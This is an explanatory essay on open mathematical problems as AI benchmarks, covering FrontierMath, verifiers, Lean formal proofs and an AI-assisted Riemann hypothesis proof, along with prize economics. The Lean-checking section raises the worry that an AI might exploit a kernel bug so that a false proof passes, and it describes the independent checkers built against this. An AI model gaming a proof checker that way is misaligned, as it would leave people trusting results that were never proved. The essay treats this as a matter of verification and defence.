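# Open research problems as tests of AI capability, and whether prizes for solving them speed up progress

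## Open problems, benchmarks and prizes: the basic ideas

An open problem is a precisely stated research question that nobody, as far as anyone knows, has answered. Mathematicians have collected such problems into lists for more than a century, and some carry prize money. More recently, researchers have used them to test artificial intelligence. A model that answers a question that specialists had failed to answer seems to have demonstrated an ability that no exam result could show.

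One famous open problem needs only addition to explain. Given a list of whole numbers and a target, do some of the numbers add up exactly to the target? For the list 14, 23, 31, 47 and 58 and the target 95, they do, since 14 + 23 + 58 = 95. Five numbers allow only 32 selections, so a person can try them all. A hundred numbers allow 2¹⁰⁰ selections, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros, which is too many for any computer to try. Cleverer methods exist, but every known one takes far too long on some lists. The open problem is whether any procedure can give the right answer for every list and target in a number of steps that never exceeds some fixed power of the number of digits in the input.

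This is a form of the P versus NP problem. Computer scientists usually state it for a class of puzzles whose solutions are quick to check, but a fast method for the addition puzzle would give fast methods for all of them. Nobody had announced a solution by the end of November 2026, according to *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese survey of famous problems.

By contrast, "Do some of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 47 and 58 add up to 95?" is an exam question. The examiner knows the answer and knows that a competent candidate has time to find it. Nobody has an answer key for P versus NP, and nobody knows whether present methods are enough to settle it. Failing an exam question therefore counts against a candidate much more than failing to solve an open problem, which everyone else has also failed to solve. An apparent solution to an open problem also has to be checked without an answer key.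 This is sometimes easy to do with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution has the required properties. For the addition puzzle, the verifier only has to add up the chosen numbers. Showing that no fast procedure exists would take a proof, which is much harder to check.

### Benchmarks, milestones and the end of the exam

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure or compare AI systems. In mathematics the usual score is the solve rate, the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted. A milestone is a single achievement that people take as a sign of AI progress, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released in November 2026. A milestone doesn't provide a solve rate, because one success doesn't show how many other problems the same system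 tried and failed to solve.

Most AI benchmarks used to be exams. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old format as text-only tasks with easily graded answers that expert humans can work out in several hours, and calls it obsolete. Models had reached the top of the scale on one such test after another, which researchers call saturation. By 2024, the leading models were already hard to tell apart on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. That year, systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal result, and in 2025 they scored 35, a gold-medal result. Yang-Hui He recounts both results in a lecture on AI and mathematics (He 2026, in *Calabi-Yau at 50*).

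### FrontierMath and its errors

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, released FrontierMath in November 2024 as an exam meant to stay difficult for models for longer than earlier ones. More than sixty mathematicians contributed original, unpublished problems, and the leading models of the day solved fewer than 2% of them, according to a Chinese press account, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The first 300 problems formed Tiers 1 to 3, which range from hard undergraduate questions to exploratory problems at early doctoral level. By September 2025 the best model, GPT-5, had reached 24.83%, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

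In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of fifty problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers had built from their own short research projects. Epoch AI thought some of them might remain unsolved for decades. At launch, all models together had solved three, and even those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not justified.

Every FrontierMath problem has a known answer, so a computer can do the grading. According to He, who wrote problems for Tier 4, each answer had to be one exact number of about twenty digits or more, however abstract the question. A model has virtually no chance of guessing such a number, and nobody has to read a proof. One public sample, by the number theorist Ken Ono, has an answer about seventy digits long. The drawback is that a model can reach the right number by a poor method. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be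 solved, said that earlier AI attempts used numerical shortcuts, whereas the successful one came close to his own solution.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the standard harness, in which a model can run Python code, must stop after a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and earns one point or none for its answer. When Epoch AI tested Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of AI agents, it used its own tools and had no token limit, as *AI co-mathematician* (2026) acknowledges. The system's 23 correct answers out of 48 are therefore not strictly comparable with the scores of models in the standard harness.

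OpenAI, one of the companies whose models are tested on FrontierMath, paid for the benchmark and can see much of it. This access could lead to contamination, the presence of a solution, or most of one, in the material a model was trained on or can look up. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds with results on those that Epoch AI keeps back. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the first group and 42% on the second in Tiers 1 to 3, but 25% and 55% in Tier 4. Neither gap was statistically significant, so the comparison gives no sign of contamination, though it could easily miss a modest effect because the two Tier 4 groups had only 28 and 20 problems.

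A more serious problem was errors in the questions themselves. OpenAI found more than it had expected, and Epoch AI began an audit. It used two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to look for suspect questions, which mathematicians then reviewed one by one. In June 2026 Epoch AI announced that it had dealt with errors in 42% of the questions. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4.

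| System | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | original | about 5% | 量子位 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% | Epoch AI |
| AI co-mathematician | original | 48% | *AI co-mathematician* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | corrected | 83.0% | 量子位 |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 90.2% | 量子位 |
| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 97.6% | 量子位 |

It would be a mistake to plot these scores on one curve, because for a year and a half the experts' answer key was much less reliable than it looked. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the recorded answer is wrong. Nineteen of the original fifty Tier 4 problems needed correction or removal, and if all nineteen had wrong recorded answers, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62%. The older scores probably understate what the models could do, but the totals don't show by how much.

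By September 2026, at least one model had solved each Tier 4 problem, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Each problem's author had already solved it and could reduce it to a number, so sufficient methods were known to exist. On a separate benchmark of 68 open problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two. One commentator's conclusion that AI can now solve a generic, well-defined research problem about 90% of the time therefore goes too far.

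### Where the open problems come from

That separate benchmark reflects one of Epoch AI's recommendations for getting past saturation, which is to set tasks that no human expert has completed. Three collections come up often.

**Hilbert's problems.** In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert gave a lecture in Paris on problems for the coming century, and the published list had 23. There was no prize money, but solving one earned a mathematician a reputation. One of the problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

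**Erdős problems.** The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of problems, many of them a sentence or two long, and offered small cash rewards for some. A website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom listed 652 of them as open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 of these open problems, chosen for interest and difficulty.

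**The Millennium Prize Problems.** In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that the financier Landon T. Clay had set up with the mathematician Arthur Jaffe, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems, including P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis. The institute has awarded one prize so far, to Grigori Perelman for proving the Poincaré conjecture, and he turned it down.

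### Lean and formal proof

Few of these problems have a numerical answer. Most call for a proof, and an ordinary proof is an essay: it leaves out steps that the author trusts the reader to fill in. A formal proof leaves out nothing. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013, is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

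```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state that if *a* is twice some number *m*, and *b* is twice some number *n*, then there is a *k* such that *a* + *b* is twice *k* (∃ means "there exists"). The proof, which follows the word `by`, takes *m* and *n*, uses *m* + *n* as *k*, and leaves the arithmetic to a built-in routine called `omega`. If `m + n` were changed to `m + n + 1`, Lean would reject the proof. An author who has no proof yet can type `sorry` in its place. Lean then accepts the theorem provisionally, with a warning, and others can build on it.

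Larger proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean over many years. He reports that mathematicians now trust a proof checked against Mathlib at least as much as one that has passed the strictest peer review. Lean checks the proof, but not whether the statement is the right one. If the third line had read `∃ k, a + b = k`, Lean would have accepted a proof of something trivial under the same name. Someone still has to read the statement and confirm that it matches the problem.

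### Prizes and grants

Sponsors can fund work on research problems in several ways, which differ in when they pay and who bears the cost of failure. An inducement prize is a reward announced in advance for whoever first meets a stated goal. The sponsor pays only for success, and those who fail bear their own costs. A recognition prize rewards work already done. The best-known example in mathematics is the Fields Medal, whose 2026 winners were Yu Deng, John Pardon, Jacob Tsimerman and Hong Wang. A recognition prize may still motivate people who hope to win it, but it doesn't give them a specific goal.

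A grant pays for work in advance, whether or not it succeeds, so the funder carries the risk. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, for instance, holds a multi-year grant from a British research council to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. He reports that in September 2026 Claude completed a formal proof of the theorem in eleven days, though by a somewhat different route from Buzzard's. A prize would have gone to whoever finished first, but the grant still supports Buzzard's team, which has yet to complete its own route.

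The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) lists the aims of the Millennium Prizes as showing the public that mathematics is unfinished, stressing the value of working on the deepest problems, and recognising historic achievements. It does not list getting answers sooner, although the prizes offer a fixed sum for a fixed target, as a pure inducement prize would. The institute cares more about the new methods that a solution requires, which often prove useful far from the original problem. Economists call a benefit a spillover when it goes to people other than those who did the research or paid for it. The money is also not always what attracts people to a problem. When OpenAI's agents solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the computing cost at least $10 million by the estimate in Daily Baltic's *AI helps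 tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). OpenAI said that it would not seek the $1 million prize.

Anyone who uses open problems to test AI, judges the results or decides whether to offer a prize faces three questions: what solving a problem measures, what it does not measure, and whether paying for solutions helps research. The first two concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure.

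## Choosing unsolved problems for a test

How a problem was chosen partly determines what anyone can conclude from its solution. Test builders have to find open problems, rate them before anyone has solved them, work out how to recognise a solution, and decide what to do about problems that may not have one. Epoch AI has documented these choices in unusual detail for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark it runs separately from the exam-style FrontierMath. A pilot with 14 problems was online by January 2026, and Epoch AI expanded the set to 50 on 31 July.

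OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath. Epoch AI owns the new benchmark outright and developed it with support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Most of the cost goes to paying mathematicians, and Epoch AI recovers some of it by selling access to the verifiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* names OpenAI as the only buyer so far. OpenAI can therefore check its own models' attempts, and its competitors could do the same if they paid.

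### Existing lists and lists built for AI

The easiest way to build a test is to collect problems that people have already written down. Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench* describes how the company gathered 14,865 of them in two days, with a link to the source of each. A collection that large is broad, but two days is too short to establish how hard people have tried to solve each problem, or whether anyone would care about the answer.

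Older lists also reflect the tastes of the people who made them. One example is the Open Problem Garden, a website that gives problems star ratings, where tchow (2008) posted *Inverse Galois Problem*, a famous question about symmetry. The site lists 228 problems in graph theory, one in probability and none on partial differential equations, a very different mix from that of mathematical research as a whole.

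Problems on the same list can also vary a great deal in quality. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) dismisses as obscure ten Erdős problems that OpenAI announced as solved in October 2025. But Erdős also posed the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, put it in a "top 10" on 16 April 2026. According to *A Discovery by Accident?* (vzocca), he wanted to correct the impression that Erdős problems were trivial puzzles nobody had tried. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about the problem a month later, so Bloom's judgment that it was important came before the result.

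An old list does have the advantage that nobody chose its problems with AI in mind. Epoch AI tries to preserve this advantage. Working mathematicians propose problems from their own research that they want solved, and Epoch AI does not look for problems that are especially hard for machines. An editorial board then reviews the proposals. Its members are Bloom, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis.

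Another test, First Proof, used ten unpublished problems from its authors' own work (Harvey, 2026, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*). Keeping problems unpublished limits contamination, but it also means there is no public record of other people trying and failing to solve them.

### Rating problems before anyone has solved them

Epoch AI sorts its problems into four tiers of significance. The definitions in this table paraphrase Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, and the examples come from its pilot announcement, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*.

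| Tier | Definition | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | At least ten years old; at least two independent teams have worked on it; it connects to broader questions, but no large research programme treats it as a priority | Build networks of a stated size that avoid certain patterns of triangles |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical work were at this level; few people outside the subfield would take much interest | Construct surfaces of a certain type with as many singular points as desired, in a number system where 1 + 1 + 1 = 0 |
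| Major Advance | A typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would notice and probably learn the outline of the solution | Find a polynomial whose Galois group is M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know; a candidate for one of the year's best results | Give a procedure that decides whether a knot comes undone when one strand passes through another exactly once |

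Epoch AI chose the lower tier when two seemed plausible, because downgrading a problem after someone had solved it would be disappointing.

Rating problems in advance makes it harder for sceptics to dismiss a problem as unimportant once a machine has solved it, or for the company that built the machine to exaggerate its importance. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as "essentially a preregistration" of how interesting the problems are, a term for publishing a study's plan before its results are in. It also listed in advance the circumstances in which it would discount a solution, including when most of the work was already in an existing paper, when the solver relied mainly on computing power, and when the verifier accepted something weaker than the contributor had intended.

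The arrangement has worked only partly. The first AI solution that Epoch AI announced was to a problem about hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting it from GPT-5.4 Pro. The mathematician Will Brian had contributed the problem and rated it Moderately Interesting. It was a conjecture that he and Paul Larson made in a 2019 paper but could not prove. In Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Brian recalls that he had wondered whether the model's approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. He planned to publish the solution, as he had predicted when he rated the problem.

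In July Epoch AI removed the problem anyway, having decided that it was not notable enough. (The problem, a conjecture from 2019, also fails the ten-year rule in the July definition.) In March it had withdrawn another problem that an AI had solved, on the grounds that no solution would be publishable in its own right. So AI had solved both of the problems that Epoch AI dropped as too minor. An innocent explanation is that a solution often reveals that a problem was easier or narrower than it looked, but rating problems in advance should limit such revisions. The original ratings are on record, so anyone can see that the standard changed.

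Difficulty is harder to rate than significance. Epoch AI asked the pilot's contributors how long the mathematician best placed to solve a problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and many warned that these guesses might be no better than noise. They also estimated how many mathematicians had made a serious attempt, with answers from 2–4 to 50–100. The second estimate is probably the better guide to difficulty, because it is about something that has already happened.

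The board members have doubts about the ratings too. In the commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom says that mathematicians have often overestimated a problem's difficulty until someone found a short and elegant proof, and that this may happen with some of these problems. He also thinks every mathematician will find some of the choices baffling, because tastes differ, even on the board. Litt admits that he "frankly" does not care for some problems on the list, though he defers to the specialists.

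### M23: quick to check, hard to find

The Major Advance problem in the table is to find a polynomial, an expression such as x³ − 2, with a particular kind of symmetry. A polynomial's roots are the values of x that make it zero, and a polynomial whose highest power is x²³ has 23 of them.

The roots of a polynomial can be related to one another. For example, the roots of x³ − 3x + 1 are about 1.532, 0.347 and −1.879. Squaring any of them and subtracting 2 gives the next in the list, and the last leads back to the first. Moving every root one place along preserves this pattern, but swapping just two breaks it. The Galois group of a polynomial is the set of rearrangements of its roots that preserve every such relation. For this polynomial, the group has three members, including the one that moves nothing. The roots of x³ − 2 have no relation of this kind, so all six rearrangements belong to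 its Galois group, as Terence Tao's *Third SAIR competition* (2026) explains.

M23 is a collection of 10,200,960 of the roughly 2.6 × 10²² possible rearrangements of 23 objects. Nearly every polynomial of degree 23 has all the possible rearrangements in its Galois group. Epoch AI asked for a polynomial whose Galois group is exactly M23 and whose coefficients are whole numbers of fewer than 100 digits.

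The question is part of the inverse Galois problem, which asks whether every finite group of symmetries comes from a polynomial with rational coefficients. M23 is one of the 26 "sporadic" groups, basic building blocks of symmetry that don't belong to any infinite family. Mathematicians had settled the question for the other 25 in the 1980s, though MathWorld notes that one of those constructions contained a calculation error and had to be replaced. According to *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q* (Jackson, 2026), every attempt to settle it for M23 then failed for nearly four decades. Noam Elkies came close in 2013, when he found four polynomials with the right symmetry, but their coefficients were not all rational.

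Checking a candidate is fairly easy. A computer picks a prime number, replaces each coefficient with its remainder after division by that prime, and factors the resulting polynomial. Apart from a few exceptional primes, the degrees of the factors show how one member of the Galois group shuffles the roots. If the factors have degrees 13 and 10, for example, some member moves 13 roots around in a cycle. M23 has no such member, so the candidate fails. A wrong candidate almost always fails after a few primes. Confirming a correct one takes a more thorough calculation, which mathematicians do with an algebra program called Magma.

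Finding a candidate is hard because more than 10²³⁰⁰ polynomials fit within the digit limit, and almost all of them are wrong. Six mathematicians succeeded in the summer of 2026 without searching through polynomials. *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q* (Huang, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) explains that they started from the group and worked towards a family of geometric curves. Any curve in the family would yield a suitable polynomial if rational numbers were enough to describe it. The standard method guarantees this when a family contains exactly one curve. They examined all 86 families that the method could use for M23, but the smallest non-empty family had seven curves, so the guarantee did not apply.

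With seven curves, mathematicians would expect them to be so closely related that none has a rational description. The team computed them to at least 40 digits and found that one was separate from the other six and did have a rational description. They have no conceptual explanation for this. One of the resulting polynomials begins x²³ + 46x²¹ − 598x²⁰, and its largest coefficient has only 11 digits. Constructing the polynomials took 11 hours on one core of a desktop processor, so the hard part was deciding which curves were worth computing, not getting enough computing power.

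Epoch AI's staff estimated in *Inverse Galois* that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried the problem and that an expert would need 3 to 12 months to solve it. A team of six started work at a workshop in late May, and Epoch AI marked the problem as solved on 11 August. Working full time for those eleven weeks, the six would have put in about fifteen months between them, so the time estimate looks reasonable, although AI models considerably sped up the team's computations.

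### The bias towards things that can be built

A program can check a proposed solution to the M23 problem because the problem asks for an object. The same is true of another problem on the list, the Hadamard matrix of order 668. This matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. To check one, a computer needs only to compare 222,778 pairs of rows. Levent Alpöge announced one, made with Claude and two other people, in a post on X in August 2026. Nechita (2026) remarks in *New Hadamard matrices* that the post contained more or less all of the mathematics.

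Many questions do not take this form. Romik points out, for example, that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would qualify for the benchmark, since a single counterexample would be enough, but a proof would not. The checkable problems come mostly from combinatorics and number theory. They leave out most theory building, the work of finding the concepts that make a whole class of questions answerable. Litt expects the benchmark to miss "vast swathes" of mathematics for this reason.

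Some of the verifiers can provide strong evidence of a general solution, but not proof. When a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, for example, Epoch AI can ask for an algorithm and run it on large numbers for which nobody has a construction.

Epoch AI says it would ideally draw a random sample from all unsolved problems. It accepts a biased sample because the alternative is to have experts read long proofs, which takes a lot of work and still lets errors through. Checking proofs in Lean would remove the need for expert readers, but Epoch AI wanted to include problems that are hard to state in Lean and to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to write formal proofs. Bloom defends the choice for the second reason and regards lists of formal conjectures as a complement.

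The bias would matter most if AI were unusually good at building objects, because progress on the benchmark would then exaggerate progress elsewhere. Romik predicted in July that for at least a year AI breakthroughs would lean heavily towards counterexamples and rare objects. The results since then don't fit that forecast well. In October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 of them, or 21%, as counterexamples. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous AI result of the year, followed in November, and the benchmark's format would have excluded it. The 21% isn't conclusive, because it depends on what OpenAI asked its model to do, and a fair comparison would need the solve rate for each kind of problem. But it is hard to maintain that AI succeeds only where there is something to build.

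Epoch AI hoped that some of the constructions would be hard enough to require new theory anyway. M23 is mildly disappointing in this respect. The staff who rated it thought that most solutions should open new avenues of research, but Huang and colleagues describe their work as relying on longstanding knowledge and techniques. The unexplained behaviour of the seven curves is new, though, and may yet lead to further research.

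### Problems that may have no solution

An open problem may ask for an object that does not exist, or for one that exists but is too large for the verifier to handle. Usually the verifier can only check a proposed object. For example, a program can confirm that a polynomial has the right Galois group, but not that no such polynomial exists.

For the pilot, Epoch AI aimed for problems that the contributor thought at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated, although many contributors who gave figures between 50% and 80% were very unsure of them. M23 was one of the safest, at 95–99%. The July set is riskier. It still excludes problems that most mathematicians think have no solution, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, but it includes important ones on which there is no clear consensus. One of them amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions.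 By adding up very rough guesses, Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the problems are unsolvable and that the share is probably, or "hopefully", below 40%.

On a set of 50, that means between 5 and 20 impossible problems, so a perfect mathematician would solve between 30 and 45. Nobody knows the true maximum, and Litt concludes that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated". We therefore learn very little from a model's failure on any single problem, but more from its failure on every problem in a tier. Epoch AI encourages readers to draw conclusions at that level, for instance that AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but has not yet made a major advance.

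Estimates of solvability can also change. In September 2026 Epoch AI withdrew a problem about stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, which are numbers that arise in the study of symmetry, because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. It had already removed the Breakthrough example in the table. Epoch AI's *Deciding Unknotting Number One* explains that the verifier would not have detected correct solutions reliably enough. This fault is as bad for a test as an impossible problem, because a model could solve the problem and get no credit.

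### A test that only one solver can pass

Epoch AI gives the models it tests a web search tool, so they can look up any published solution. It therefore retires each problem once a human or machine has solved it. It dropped one problem before the benchmark was finished because mathematicians had published a solution.

When the pilot came out, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the warm-ups, which are easier variants with known answers, but showed little promise on the open problems. They sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped trying to solve it. AI had solved three of the open problems by the end of July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In August, Epoch AI credited the M23 solution to humans, because it was not clear that the core ideas had come from AI, and provisionally credited the Hadamard matrix solution to AI. In September, it added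 a third label, "human + AI", for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and moved several problems into that category. It suggests counting these as AI solutions if a simple split between human and AI is needed.

Because solved problems are removed, the benchmark produces no percentage scores, and two models released six months apart face different sets. The remaining problems also get harder on average. Suppose 10 of the 50 problems are impossible and AI solves 20 of the others. The impossible share then rises from a fifth to a third, and the solvable problems that remain are ones everyone has failed to solve. Bloom and Litt both expect bursts of solutions followed by lulls. A lull would probably occur even if the models were improving steadily, though it might also mean that they have stopped improving.

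Solving a problem first does not prove that a model is the best, either. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem, Epoch AI ran other models on it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and another version of GPT-5.4 all solved it at least some of the time. Such comparisons are possible only for a short while, before the solution spreads. A problem that asks for a new record also loses value as a test after one improvement. Epoch AI plans to keep testing models against the new record, but beating it means less because nobody has yet spent years trying and failing to do so.

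A tester can compare models fairly by giving them all the same problems and the same budget before any solutions are public, as Adamczewski and Bloom did with the Erdős problems. Once a problem is solved, though, it can't be used for later tests of this kind. Epoch AI has to pay a mathematician to write a replacement for each problem that is solved.

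## Checking a solution that no one has seen before

Four common ways to check a solution without an answer key are to run a verifier, check a formal proof in Lean, ask experts to read the argument, or ask other AI models to judge it. They differ greatly in the resources they require and in how far a favourable verdict can be trusted.

### Verifiers

Once written, a verifier usually costs very little to run. Epoch AI's open problems all come with one. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare their own benchmark with HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems that also relies on automatic checks. Some of these checks test whether a mathematical object has the required properties, and others compare numbers.

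A program can check a Hadamard matrix conclusively by comparing every pair of rows, but a program that compares numbers to a limited precision can accept a wrong answer. For example, e^(π√163) differs from 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, but it is not a whole number. A verifier that ignored such small differences would treat the two as equal, and no one would discover the mistake without computing more digits.

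Faults in the verifier are harder to notice. If it tests a weaker property than the problem requires, running it again gives the same wrong result. Someone has to examine the solution it accepted or independently write a second verifier.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Most famous problems call for a proof, and for these Lean is the closest thing to a verifier. The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis, stated by Riemann in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) that encodes the distribution of the primes. The function equals zero at certain points, some of which are easy to find and are called trivial. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would give the best possible control over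 how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

By October 2026, AI had already made partial progress towards the Riemann Hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker statement. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that AI had shown that the non-trivial zeros lie within 3/8 of the critical line.

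Levent Alpöge had been working with Claude for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the timeline in Alpöge's note on the proof. The timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result about Stepanov determinants, and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a wider family of functions.

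The proof adapts Sergei Stepanov's argument for a counterpart of the hypothesis that was proved long ago. The counterpart concerns function fields, number systems in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses repeated zeros. For instance, (x − 1)² has a double zero at 1, and its derivative, 2(x − 1), is zero there too. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the argument did not carry over to them.

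Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two techniques from a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length X, the chain would have √X links, which Alpöge expected would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

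On 20 November he released 175,187 files containing about 17.4 million lines of Lean, along with a four-page note. There was no paper, because written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A referee reading a page every ten minutes would have needed about twenty years of full-time work.

### Certification in a day

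Computers needed only hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that Lean had compiled every file without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. The next day the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the announcement, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

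1. Does the formal statement match the conjecture? Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which came out of a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It was more than a year old, so nobody had tailored it to this proof.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it, and all obtained the same exported proof.
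3. Does the code prove that statement? A library of this size could give a familiar term a new meaning somewhere. The community therefore wrote a file that contains only the hypothesis and draws only on Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, written separately and in different programming languages, accepted it.

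The fourth question became more pressing during 2026. Lean uses a small program, the kernel, to check each step of a proof. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents had proved very good at finding bugs in it. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an agent try this unless asked to. Even so, he supervised Claude in writing a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as the underlying set theory is consistent.

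This is somewhat circular, because Claude wrote con-leche and Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But two older checkers, nanoda and lean4lean, also accepted the Riemann proof. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check run on computers at the University of Waterloo. It listed the axioms that the proof assumes and found only Lean's three standard ones. Any gap filled with `sorry` would have appeared in this list. The proof checker Nanoda also accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend.

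On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. (A more readable edition has 300,000 lines.) The theorem statements are identical to the originals. Rubinstein reported the next day that six kernels had accepted the short version in a five-hour run.

These checks establish that the theorem is true, but they don't explain why. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove outright. This matters for the Millennium Prize because the Clay Mathematics Institute wants people to understand a solution as well as know that it is correct.

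Formal checking used to take far too much work for everyday use. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal balls, took about 20 years of human work (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Now any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can check their own results in Lean, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) explains how. The longest proofs still need large machines. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after the company gave him access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

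### Formal statements that mean something else

Lean checks a proof but not whether its statement is the intended one, and the difference can be a single symbol. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The following code looks like a proof of it:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h2 : n > 2) (heven : Even n) :
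    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → p + q = n :=
  ⟨0, 0, fun h => absurd h.1 Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
```

The theorem is that for every even *n* greater than 2 there are numbers *p* and *q* such that, *if* both are prime, they add up to *n*. The proof uses 0 for both. Zero is not prime, so the condition is not met and the statement is true. Replacing the arrow → ("if … then") with ∧ ("and") would turn the theorem into Goldbach's conjecture, and this proof would fail.

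A tester can catch many such mistakes by trying to derive an easy consequence from the statement. The correct version implies that some pair of primes adds up to 100, but this doesn't follow from the faulty one, which implies nothing about any pair of primes.

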